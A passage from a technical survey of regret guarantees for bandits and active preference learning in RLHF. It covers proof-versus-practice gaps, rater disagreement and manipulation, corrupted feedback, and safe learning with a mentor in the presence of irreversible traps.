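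The support chatbot with free feedback shows why. A rule with the lowest possible expected regret stops using a reply as soon as the evidence against it is just strong enough for the horizon. If reply A fails with its first ten customers, such a rule is unlikely to use it again for the remaining 10,000 or so. Since A works 70% of the time, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. For a longer horizon the rule would require more failures, but their number grows only like ln T. Each extra failure multiplies the probability by 0.3, so the probability of wrongly abandoning A falls like a power of T, here about T^(−1.3).

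The learner could also go wrong by overrating reply B, but it would need thousands of lucky results to keep doing so. Fan and Glynn proved that when regret is large, the averages of the worse arms are almost always close to their true values. The records would therefore look as normal as those of the greedy chatbot that dropped A after one failure.

The risk is negligible for this operator, because a six-in-a-million chance of losing about 1,000 units adds 0.006 units to the expected regret. The exponent of −1.3 is also better than the −1 for normally distributed rewards, where a single result can be arbitrarily bad. The heavy tail matters more to someone who minds one large loss more than many small ones. Under the conditions that give the 1/x tail, average squared regret grows roughly in proportion to T or faster, although average regret grows only like ln T.

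A proved bound also may not hold if the rule's assumptions are wrong. How many bad results it takes for a rule to give up on an arm depends on how noisy the rewards are assumed to be. If they are noisier than that, misleading streaks are more common, but the rule still gives up just as early. For KL-UCB with two arms and normally distributed rewards, Fan and Glynn showed that regret then grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − s), where s is the assumed variance divided by the true variance.

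| True variance ÷ assumed variance | Growth of regret | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln T | 9 | 14 |
| 1.1 | T^0.09 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | T^0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | T^0.9 | 4,000 | 250,000 |

Fan and Glynn stress that even a slight error destroys logarithmic regret. That is correct in the limit, but with a 10% error in the variance, the power of T doesn't overtake ln T until about 10^17 rounds, ignoring constants. Underestimating the variance by half is a more practical concern, as is correlation between successive rewards, which could arise if an annotator is stricter on some days than others. If this correlation is 0.5, regret grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3), even if the rule uses the right variance.

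The remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn showed that exploring 1 + b times as much reduces the chance of regret above x to about x^−(1+b) or less. They also proved that any rule that achieves this on every problem must have at least 1 + b times the minimum expected regret. Doubling exploration for the chatbot would raise its minimum expected regret from about 41 units to 82. For normally distributed rewards, doubling exploration has the same effect as doubling the assumed variance, so it also protects the operator if the annotators' feedback has up to twice the expected variance.

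Some older rules already have this protection. The common UCB radius, √(2 ln T / m), is the right size for normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1, but success-or-failure rewards have a variance of at most ¼. For these rewards, the rule therefore explores at least four times as much as it would with a radius scaled to their variance. This makes its regret bound look wasteful but gives it a margin of safety.

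### Proving one algorithm and running another

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), Ji, He and Gu proved that an algorithm called APPO needs a limited number of preference queries. They then trained a language model with a different algorithm, ADPO.

APPO assumes that a reply's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For each prompt, it pairs a reply drawn at random from all possible replies with the one that looks best on an optimistic estimate. It asks a person to compare the two only if it has too little data about the features on which they differ. Ji and colleagues proved that, however long APPO runs, its regret is of order d²/Δ and its number of queries is of order d²/Δ², apart from logarithmic factors, where Δ is the smallest gap in reward between a best reply and any worse one.

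The proof separates the rounds with a query from those without. Each query adds information about the d weights, so uncertainty can exceed the threshold in only a limited number of rounds. In the other rounds, the threshold is low enough that the chosen reply is less than Δ worse than the best. Every suboptimal reply is at least Δ worse, so the chosen reply must be the best one and the regret is zero.

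The bound requires the learner to know Δ in advance. The regret counts only the reply that looked best and ignores the randomly drawn one, however bad it is. The constants are also enormous. With ten features, rewards between −½ and ½ and a Δ of 0.1, the proof allows for more than ten trillion queries. The dataset that Ji and colleagues used has about 62,000 pairs of replies, so APPO with these settings would have asked about nearly all of them.

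ADPO takes its pairs from the existing dataset and uses the rewards implied by the language model. It queries a label when the two predicted rewards differ by less than a threshold, and otherwise trains the model on the model's own predicted preference. (The formula in the paper reverses the inequality, but only this version fits the text and the reported numbers of queries.)

APPO and ADPO define uncertainty differently. APPO queries for feedback when it lacks relevant data, while ADPO does so when the predicted rewards are close. ADPO can therefore miss cases where the model is confidently wrong, as uncertainty sampling did with polite threats, and it then trains the model on those mistakes.

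Ji and colleagues compared ADPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. They compared average scores over six benchmarks.

| Method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without the model's guesses | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
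| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO did best with about half the labels. Its advantage seems to come from training on its own guesses at the labels of pairs it doesn't query, because the version without guesses did slightly worse than simply stopping DPO early. The theorem doesn't cover this training, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "cannot be directly applied to ADPO". The version without guesses is closer to APPO, which learns nothing from pairs it doesn't query. ADPO's advantage is also small and uneven. Compared with full DPO, it gained 3.6 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, but lost more than a point each on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

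*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* has a similar gap between theory and practice. Its proved method tries to find out which reply people prefer in every pair of a given set. The main term in its bound on the number of labels is proportional to

ρ* = min over allocations of labels [max over pairs (uncertainty² / reward difference²)].

A problem is hard if some pair has nearly equal rewards and even the best allocation of labels leaves a lot of uncertainty about that pair. The paper also gives a lower bound for any method that is reliable on all such problems. Ignoring logarithmic factors and fixed constants, the main term is within a factor of about 3 of this lower bound if no reward difference exceeds 3. If some differences are as large as 10, which means almost everyone agrees about those pairs, the factor can be about 2,750.

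The method covered by the theorem begins with a warm-up phase to roughly estimate the rewards. For the paper's simulation, which has 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula for this phase gives more than six million labels at a 5% error rate. After its main phase, the method must also repeat all of that phase's questions, because its confidence bound doesn't cover questions chosen based on earlier answers. The simulation used a "practical version" with 75 warm-up labels, which kept all its answers and didn't repeat the questions. This version beat five other methods, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

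### Approximate Thompson sampling

Even a small departure from the algorithm analyzed in a proof can invalidate the guarantee. Thompson sampling needs random draws from the posterior, the distribution of the learner's beliefs given the data. For large models the posterior is too hard to compute exactly, so engineers approximate it. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that keeping the approximation close to the true posterior at all times does not guarantee sublinear regret, however small the permitted error.

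In their example, the arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, but the learner initially expects 0.1 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. Suppose it has played the second arm long enough to know that its average is 0.5. Exact Thompson sampling then tries the first arm about once every five rounds and soon discovers that it is better. If the approximation shrinks every standard deviation to 0.3 times its correct value, the learner tries the first arm only about once every 260 rounds. In 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds each, this learner mostly played the worse arm. An approximation with standard deviations 4.5 times too large also had higher regret than exact sampling, because it explored too much.

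In the theorem's worst case, the learner's initial beliefs favour the wrong arm so strongly that an approximation can ignore the better arm completely and still count as close. The learner then never gets the data that would correct its beliefs, so the approximation continues to count as close.

Forced exploration fixes this if the measure of error heavily penalizes giving weight to options that have almost no probability under the true posterior. The learner keeps trying every arm, but more and more rarely, as in Robbins's 1952 rule. For example, if it plays a random arm with probability 1/t in round t, it makes only about ten random plays in 10,000 rounds. Phan and colleagues proved that, under this condition, forced exploration makes regret sublinear even if the approximation is quite poor.

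With less strict measures of error, the approximation can choose the wrong arm a fixed fraction of the time forever, and forced exploration doesn't help. The loss can still be small in practice if that fraction is low. Phan and colleagues also point out that low regret is still possible with a small error. But the guarantee for exact Thompson sampling no longer applies, so anyone using an approximation has to test it or find another theorem.

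### When the unproved rule does better

Rules with guarantees can also lose to rules without them, as they sometimes did in the tests with costly observations. The greedy method in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* is a more recent example of a rule without guarantees doing better.

Several earlier methods with worst-case guarantees choose questions that reduce uncertainty about the rewards in general. But a learner that only needs to know which reply people prefer can stop asking about a pair once the confidence interval for the reward difference excludes zero, even if the interval is still wide. The greedy rule therefore asks about the pair with the largest value of

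width of the interval on each side − |estimated reward difference|.

The greedy rule favours pairs that are both uncertain and close in reward. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a reward difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. A method that reduces all uncertainty equally has to give every pair roughly as many labels as the hardest one needs, or about 100 × 100 = 10,000 before constants and logarithmic factors. The greedy rule needs about 200, because it soon stops querying the easy pairs. The paper proves this for problems of this form, but gives no general guarantee for the greedy rule.

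On a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, the greedy rule was consistently more accurate than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. Two of the alternatives use selection criteria from earlier papers with worst-case guarantees. One of these, D-optimal design, did well early but then improved little, because it did not use the answers when choosing questions. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up. When the trained reward models were used to pick the best of eight replies, the results again favoured the greedy rule, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

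The people who proposed the greedy rule ran these tests themselves, and they trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model. They measured average accuracy on one dataset, whereas the guarantees for the competing rules limit the loss on the worst possible problem. A rule that protects against the worst case has to collect some labels that most problems don't require, so it isn't surprising that such a rule does less well on a typical problem.

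Lacking a guarantee didn't in itself make a rule better, though. In the simulation with 100 pairs, 40 had small reward differences that depended largely on one combination of features. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on those 40 and learned little about the rest, and it did much worse than every other method. That simulation didn't include the greedy rule, so the paper doesn't directly compare its proved method with its unproved one.

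### Mistakes in proofs

A published proof may be wrong, as the first analysis of ensemble sampling was. *Modeling Human Decision-making*, a paper on bandit algorithms, corrects another set of flawed proofs in an appendix. The original proofs treated the number of times the learner selects an arm as independent of the rewards it receives, but the learner uses those rewards to select arms. For example, if a greedy chatbot has tried reply A only once in thousands of rounds, that one trial almost certainly failed, so A's average is zero, not 70%. A minor change repaired the proofs. This mistake is easy to make when analyzing any rule that chooses its own data.

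Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle can rule out this kind of mistake by checking every step. Researchers have begun to use them for bandits:

- Degenne and Rauber, in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, prove regret bounds for a UCB rule and for explore-then-commit, which is the plan of judging each reply a fixed number of times and then choosing one.
- Faber (2025), in *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL*, verifies guarantees for a UCB rule in Isabelle.
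- *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) includes a Lean proof of a regret bound for linear bandits. It assumes 12 standard results about matrices without proving them.
- *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) checks regret bounds for online learning in Lean, but leaves the statements about probability on paper.

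These are mostly textbook results. LeanMachineLearning, a library with bounds for the same two rules as Degenne and Rauber's project, calls those bounds a "first proof of concept". None of these projects covers paid observations or preference queries.

*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that the proof assistant Lean can check a proof automatically, but only human experts can judge whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. A proof could pass Lean's check even if its definition of regret ignored one of the two replies in each comparison, as Ji and colleagues' definition does.

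AI systems are making proofs much easier to write and check, but this doesn't make the assumptions any more likely to hold. Krishnamurthy found that in UCB proofs, once the estimates are close enough to the true averages, the rest of the argument involves no probability. A computer could check that part once for a whole family of rules. The difficulty is whether the estimates will be close. That depends on how the feedback arises, and annotators may change their standards even if the proof is correct.

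Tools that make proofs easier to produce could help with several of the other problems. Researchers have often analysed a simplified algorithm because the real one was too messy, and left constants loose because tightening them was tedious. An operator might soon be able to request a bound for the exact rule in use, with 10,000 customers and a query cost of 2. The same tools could search for small problems on which a rule fails, like the three-reply example for VPO. If researchers searched seriously and found neither a proof nor a counterexample, the lack of a proof would be somewhat stronger evidence against a rule than it has been so far, since often nobody had tried to find one.

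## Which guarantees suit feedback from people

Even if tools can soon produce a proof for almost any query rule, someone still has to choose what to prove. Most existing guarantees assume that each option has one true reward, that feedback measures it with random noise, and that the learner can make up for a mistake later. Any of these assumptions can fail when the feedback comes from people.

### When the query rule changes the answer

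Suppose a company is choosing among three replies, A, B and C. Of its raters, 60% rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. They always answer according to their rankings, and the company can ask as many questions as it likes.

If it asks about all three pairs equally often and fits a Bradley–Terry model, it ranks B first. When each reply is compared once with each of the others, B wins 1.4 times on average, A 1.2 and C 0.4. The fitted rewards follow the same order, at about 1.5 for B, 1.2 for A and 0 for C.

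A query rule that selects close contests would query only A–B and A–C, because everyone agrees about B–C. A wins 60% of both contests, so the fit ranks A first and ties B with C, although every rater prefers B to C. The data are unlimited in both cases, so the query rule changes the result, not just how quickly the fit reaches it.

A less extreme rule has the same effect. Suppose the learner starts by asking about every pair of replies equally often, then always asks about the pair whose fitted rewards are closest, which is A–B. Once it has asked about A–B twice as often as about each other pair, A's fitted reward overtakes B's and stays higher.

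This couldn't happen if the Bradley–Terry model were true. One set of rewards would fit every pair, and the estimates would converge to it under any query rule that kept linking all the replies through comparisons. No set of rewards fits every pair for the raters above, so the query rule determines which pairs the model fits more closely. Even when all pairs are queried equally often, the fitted model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, when 60% do.

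Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain why equal questioning favours B. Hidden context is anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is answering. They prove that with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other options. Their theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random. A learner that chooses its own questions breaks the second assumption, so it may rank options by a criterion that nobody chose.

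One way to correct this is the importance weighting that Beygelzimer and colleagues proposed for classifiers. If the learner asks about A–B ten times as often as about the other pairs, it counts each of those answers a tenth as much, and B comes first again. Weighting doesn't help if the rule never asks about B–C, because there are no answers about that pair to weight.

Another approach is to name the Borda winner as the target from the start. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) did this for dueling bandits, in which the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one wins. For K options and T rounds, their regret bound is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. With three replies and 10,000 rounds, that is about 670 before constants. The bound doesn't need a Bradley–Terry model or even stable preferences, and they also proved that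 no rule can achieve a better rate.

### Comparisons can't measure welfare

The Borda winner may still be the wrong choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns not to mention the grants, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

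The operator might prefer to maximize average utility, but comparisons don't contain enough information to do that. Both cases below produce the same rankings as the example with three replies.

| Utility of each reply | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the 60% group | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Case 1: the 40% group | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Case 1: average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Case 2: the 60% group | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
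| Case 2: the 40% group | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Case 2: average | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

B is much better in the first case and A in the second, but the raters give identical answers in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. They also showed that a Bradley–Terry fit does recover it if, roughly, hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. That assumption seems reasonable for careless mistakes, but much less so for disagreements about values, where one group cares strongly about a particular reply.

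Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much welfare a learner can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method learns, in the worst case and with unlimited data. Each user has private utilities between 0 and 1 and answers according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter β sets how reliably the user picks the better option. If each user answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

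(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. If users pick the worst possible reply over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. The best possible guarantee is therefore about 43% of the achievable welfare.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 19% of users value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the other 81% value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. With β = 4.6, every comparison comes out almost exactly even. The special reply has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but asking each person one question will not identify it, however many people are asked. Asking the same person several questions might, because the 19% would keep choosing it. Gölz and colleagues note this possibility but show that the limit still applies to most standard voting rules.

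Nash learning from human feedback attains the limit. It looks for a mix of replies that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted mix. It uses the win rate for each pair, so asking about some pairs more often doesn't change its result in the long run. In the example with three replies, it picks A however the company divides its questions among the pairs, as long as each pair gets enough.

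Standard RLHF has a distortion somewhere between 2.34 and 5.5 for β = 4.6, if the learner can choose any reply and draws the two replies in each comparison independently. It can do far worse when it has to stay close to a reference model. Suppose the reference model almost never produces reply c, but c dominates the comparison data:

| | Reply a | Reply b | Reply c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 95% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
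| Utility for 5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Share of draws in the comparison data | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Chance of beating c | 4.8% | 5.9% | – |

In a direct comparison, a would beat b 68% of the time. But nearly all the data on a and b come from comparisons with c, and b does slightly better against c than a does, so the fitted model ranks b above a. The learner can hardly use c, so it selects b and achieves about a quarter of the possible welfare. Gölz and colleagues proved that such losses can grow exponentially with β. A few direct questions about a and b, given enough weight, would have prevented the loss in this example.

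If the learner chooses the two replies in a pair jointly rather than independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit, even for a fixed β. Rules that favor close contests choose pairs jointly. Gölz and colleagues worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' comparisons, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, but they have not shown that its rankings are wrong. Their theorems also assume that the distribution of pairs is fixed in advance, so even the guarantee for Nash learning does not formally cover a rule that picks the next pair based on earlier answers.

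All these results concern the average user, who may be well served while a minority is not. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for separate groups. An operator can also check for signs of disagreement before trusting a single ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each reply instead of one score, using a public dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% when the two kinds of judgment were mixed without labels to tell them apart.

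The wider output was also useful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Using a score near the bottom of each reply's range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### Bad answers that don't average out

Random errors do little lasting damage. If a tired rater answers at random a fifth of the time, a preference of 70 to 30 appears as 66 to 34. The order is still right, but the learner needs about 56% more answers to be equally sure of it. A rater who clicks on the left-hand reply when tired does no more harm than this if the software shuffles the positions. Errors that consistently favour the same option are more serious, as when raters reward long replies without reading them.

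Theorists usually model such errors as corruption, where an adversary may alter the feedback and a number C limits the total alteration over all rounds. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) describes an early result for ordinary bandits in which corruption multiplied the regret bound by C, and later methods that only add a term proportional to C. If regret without corruption is 100 over 10,000 rounds and 100 answers are corrupted, this improvement lowers the bound from 10,000 to about 200, ignoring constants. For linear contextual bandits, no rule can avoid the added term.

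*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives a bound for preference queries that is sublinear whenever C grows more slowly than T. Human raters may not meet this condition. If 2% of answers are always wrong in the same direction, then C is 0.02T and the average loss may not fall to zero. An operator could still accept this, since the loss per round would be on the order of 2%. The size of the constant then matters more than the lack of sublinear regret.

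Errors in people's feedback limit how low regret can be, even if the errors fade as people learn what they want. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) models the error in a user's perceived utility at round t as at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. It proves that regret over T rounds must grow at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ, even if the learner knows ρ, and gives an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

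| ρ | Error at round 10,000, relative to round 1 | Larger of √T and T^ρ at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.75 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 4,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

With ρ = 0.75, users' errors have fallen by 90% by the end, yet the rate is ten times as high as with perfect feedback. The total error still determines the rate, and knowing that the errors fade doesn't help. Cheng and colleagues say only that their result "hints" that fading errors are no easier than arbitrary ones, because earlier bounds on arbitrary corruption concern somewhat different problems. Their own bound applies to a continuous range of options, as in some recommendation systems.

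### Preferences that change

People's preferences can also change for good reasons. Regret normally compares the learner with the best fixed option, and *ANACONDA* (2022) points out that this comparison stops being meaningful when preferences change. If one option is best for the first half of the run and another for the second, a learner that never switches can have low regret by this measure while being wrong half the time.

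Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best option in each round. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved a bound of order √(SKT), apart from logarithmic factors, for K options, T rounds and S significant switches in preferences. With two options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 450 for ten switches and 1,400 for 100, before constants. For gradual drift, their bound is of order (V × K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), where V measures the total change.

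These algorithms get feedback in every round. When feedback costs money, the advice to ask at the start and then stop is unreliable under drift, because it assumes constant success rates. Suppose the support chatbot has settled on reply A, and halfway through its 10,000 customers a change to the website cuts A's success rate from 70% to 40%. Continuing to send A would lose 1,000 units compared with switching to B. Having a judge read one exchange in 50 throughout the run would cost about 400 units. About 20 checks after the change would usually reveal the drop, after a loss of about 200 units. Switching to B at that point would save about 800 units, so under these assumptions the checks are worth buying only if such a change is more likely than not.

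The operator also has to decide whether a change in the answers is a real change in preferences or an error, because the learner can't distinguish the two from the comparisons alone. If customers have come to prefer shorter replies, the operator presumably wants a guarantee for dynamic regret, which requires the learner to follow the latest preferences. A guarantee against corruption, which limits the effect of such a shift on the learner, is presumably better when raters become stricter about spelling in the afternoon.

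### Raters who want to influence the result

A rater who cares about the outcome may answer dishonestly. In the example with three replies and equal questioning, B wins although 60% of raters prefer A. If just over a third of those raters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B would lose more than 0.2 expected wins and A would come first, without anyone misreporting their views about A. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known the Borda count is vulnerable to this kind of manipulation.

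Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what a learner can do about dishonest raters. They assumed that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They showed that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing method, which maximizes average reward, almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

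A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best average welfare in the worst case, however much data the raters provide. The proof relies on a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or only choose between two fixed options, so it can ignore what nearly everyone wants.

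They propose a compromise that fits a separate reward function for each rater, takes the median of each weight and then chooses cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. Exaggeration barely moves a median, so lying gains little. The method needs an extra assumption, that the learner can adjust each feature of its replies independently of the others. Its loss is then of order

√(d/k) + κ × k × √(d/n),

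where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater and κ measures how well the data cover the best policy. With 10 features, 100 raters and κ = 1, the first term is 0.32. The second term falls to the same level only when each rater has answered a million questions, before constants. The formula is good evidence that the idea works in principle, but few operators could use it to set a budget.

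The guarantee also conflicts with active querying. Kleine Buening and colleagues fix all the questions in advance, and a rater's incentive to be honest depends on those questions covering every possible policy, including bad ones. An efficient query rule skips most questions about bad policies. A rater who understands the rule could also use one answer to influence the next question. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats the sampling strategy and raters' incentives as a joint design problem.

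An alternative is to pay people for honest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses older schemes, such as peer prediction, that can encourage truthful answers even when nobody can check them. For learning that continues as feedback arrives, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees assume a single worker who always tells the truth. This assumption fits poorly when a crowd of workers competes for payment or influence.

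### Harm that nobody can undo

A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds is excellent if each unit is a customer who has to ask a chatbot again, but disastrous if each unit is a customer whose data the chatbot has permanently deleted. Sublinear regret allows the total number of deletions to grow without limit, as long as the average per round falls toward zero.

The exploration that protects against getting stuck makes this worse. Robbins's rule, for example, keeps returning to every option forever, including any that cause irreparable damage. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses the word "trap" for a situation from which the learner can never recover. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 every time and the other permanently reduces all rewards to 0. A learner that doesn't know which is which can't find out safely, so every algorithm has linear regret in at least one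 of the two possible worlds. Kosoy observes that algorithms with low regret under the usual assumptions "eventually enter every trap they encounter".

A learner can avoid this if it can ask a mentor what to do in the current situation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies such a learner. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the learner tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, though it never sees them. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own, and this total regret, not just the average per round, should tend to zero.

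Without further assumptions, a learner can't guarantee a low chance of catastrophe unless it keeps asking questions at a constant rate. In their proof, Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. With 1,000 sections and 10,000 rounds, a learner that asks 100 questions has to guess in at least 900 sections. Each wrong action adds at most a 0.05% risk, but about 4,500 of them produce roughly a two-thirds chance of catastrophe. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

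Their positive result needs two main assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. The other is local generalization, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. The difference in risk is at most L times the distance between the situations. The learner then works as follows:

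1. It runs a standard method that predicts the mentor's action, and sometimes asks at random to improve the predictions.
2. Before acting on a prediction, it finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise it acts on the prediction.

The predictions are rarely wrong, and a wrong one adds a risk of at most L × ε. Plaut and colleagues reduce ε as the horizon grows, so both the total regret and the share of rounds with a question tend to zero.

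*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a learner that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions are irreversible. Over T rounds, the learner's regret and its number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic and other factors, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The share of rounds in which it asks therefore falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is very slow unless n is small.

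| Dimensions (n) | Share of rounds with a question, T = 10,000 | Rounds before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 22% | 1 million |
| 5 | 46% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 66% | 10^22 |

These figures ignore constants, but a chatbot's situations surely have more than ten dimensions. The 2025 paper says that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. In practice, that means a reliable detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built yet.

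Kosoy's approach drops the measure of similarity. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how a human advisor behaves. It picks one by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for it. If any still-plausible hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the next action, the learner lets the advisor decide. Unlike the learner in the two papers on mentors, this one also sees rewards, so it can eventually perform much better than its advisor. The advisor needs to take the best action only with some small probability.

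If the learner optimizes over roughly the next H rounds, regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). For H = 10,000, those rates are 1,000 and 10. But the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the regret bound becomes informative only when H exceeds about 55 million in a case with ten hypotheses, two actions, an advisor who makes the best choice a tenth of the time, and ordinary errors that lose little.

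### The mentor has to be safe

These guarantees can be criticized for assuming an advisor who already knows how to avoid disaster. Kosoy requires an advisor who never enters a trap, even by accident. The learner treats an action as safe if every plausible hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking it. If a real advisor made a fatal slip once in a million decisions, the correct hypothesis would include that chance, and the fatal action would count as safe. The learner could then take it deliberately whenever a mistaken hypothesis made it look best.

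Plaut and colleagues allow an imperfect mentor, but they guarantee only that the learner will do almost as well as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal mistake in each round has a 63% chance of making at least one in 10,000 rounds, and the learner may be no safer. They argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up the application if no such mentor is available.

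The assumption is still weaker than it may seem. A surgeon may be unable to list every dangerous move but still be able to avoid them during an operation. The mentor also has to judge only the current case, not the learner's whole policy. But a person who answers thousands of such questions can become tired or careless, and the theorems in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* and the two papers on mentors don't allow for that.

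Two recent papers describe learners that depend less on an expert. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the learner has no mentor but can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. Its regret is sublinear, though the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the approach works only where doing nothing is safe. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets a learner query an expert and then correct the answer. Part of its regret bound depends only on the number of queries, not on the total number of rounds. That could help with experts who make predictable mistakes, but the bound does not limit irreparable losses.

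### Guarantees in order of what they protect

None of the papers above proves more than two of the following guarantees for the same rule. Their order matters because limiting the number of labels helps little if the learner is learning the wrong target, and limiting harm helps little if the mentor's answers are bad.

1. The target being learned. If all raters share one set of Bradley–Terry rewards, ordinary consistency is enough. If they don't, there are guarantees for the Borda winner and, through Nash learning, for a fixed fraction of average welfare. The guarantee for Nash learning requires a distribution of questions that doesn't depend on the answers.
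2. Robustness to bad answers. Good bounds exist for corruption and for changing preferences, as long as the total amount of either grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Protection against strategic raters is only approximate, and it requires linear rewards, questions fixed in advance and a great many answers.
3. A limit on labels. Such limits exist for linear rewards and for finite sets of pairs, usually with truthful raters who share one reward function, and often with constants too large to plan a budget.
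4. A limit on harm. Such limits exist for a learner that can ask a safe mentor, if it can recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly or has a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth. They are informative only for problems with very few dimensions or very long horizons.

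## What experiments with active querying have found

The simplest way to query feedback is to choose questions at random. This takes no effort, and a learner that keeps doing it will eventually cover every group of cases. An active rule, which chooses questions using what the learner has already seen, is worth using only if the learner gets more from the same number of answers. Researchers have compared the two for preference learning since at least 2017. Active rules helped in some experiments and made no difference or did harm in others, and nearly all the answers came from computers instead of people.

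### Robots and video games

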